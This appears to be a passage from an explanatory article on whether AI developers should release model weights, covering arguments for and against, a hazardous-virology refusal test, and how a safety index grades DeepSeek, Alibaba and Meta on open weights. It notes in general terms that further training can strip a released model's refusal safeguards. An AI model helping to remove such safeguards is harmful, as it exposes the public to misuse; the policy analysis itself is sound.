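The argument for release is that more people can look for problems when they don't need the developer's permission. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models are safer for this reason and because they prevent a few companies from holding too much power. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

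The argument against releasing a model's weights is that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and more training can undo this. If someone discovers a serious danger after release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one or cut off a user who misuses it.

Much depends on what the model can do. If it gives criminals little that they couldn't get elsewhere, outside scrutiny is probably worth more than the safeguards. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, a single copy without safeguards might cause a disaster, and later research couldn't undo the release.

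Developers' ability to add safeguards after release matters for safety. One of the Center for AI Safety's tests measures whether models refuse hazardous expert-level questions about viruses. R1 got the worst possible score, which implies that it refused none of them, so there were few safeguards of this kind to remove. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro got the same score. But Google can add a filter for everyone who uses Gemini, while DeepSeek can't add one to the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

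The safety index reflects both sides of the argument. It considers open weights under three indicators.

| Indicator | Effect of releasing the weights | DeepSeek's R1 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting safeguards from further training | Counts against the company unless the model resists tampering | Released without such protection | Weights not released |
| User privacy | Counts in its favor, because people can run the model privately | Available | Not available |
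| Support for outside safety research | Counts in its favor | Weights of its best model available | Only weights of less capable models available |

The experts decided for themselves how much each of these indicators counted, so we can't calculate whether releasing R1 raised or lowered DeepSeek's grade. It didn't help in existential safety, where DeepSeek scored zero even though the institute listed its open weights as support for research. Two of the experts questioned whether releasing the weights of the most advanced models should count as a benefit. The institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights but didn't mention the subject in its recommendations for DeepSeek.
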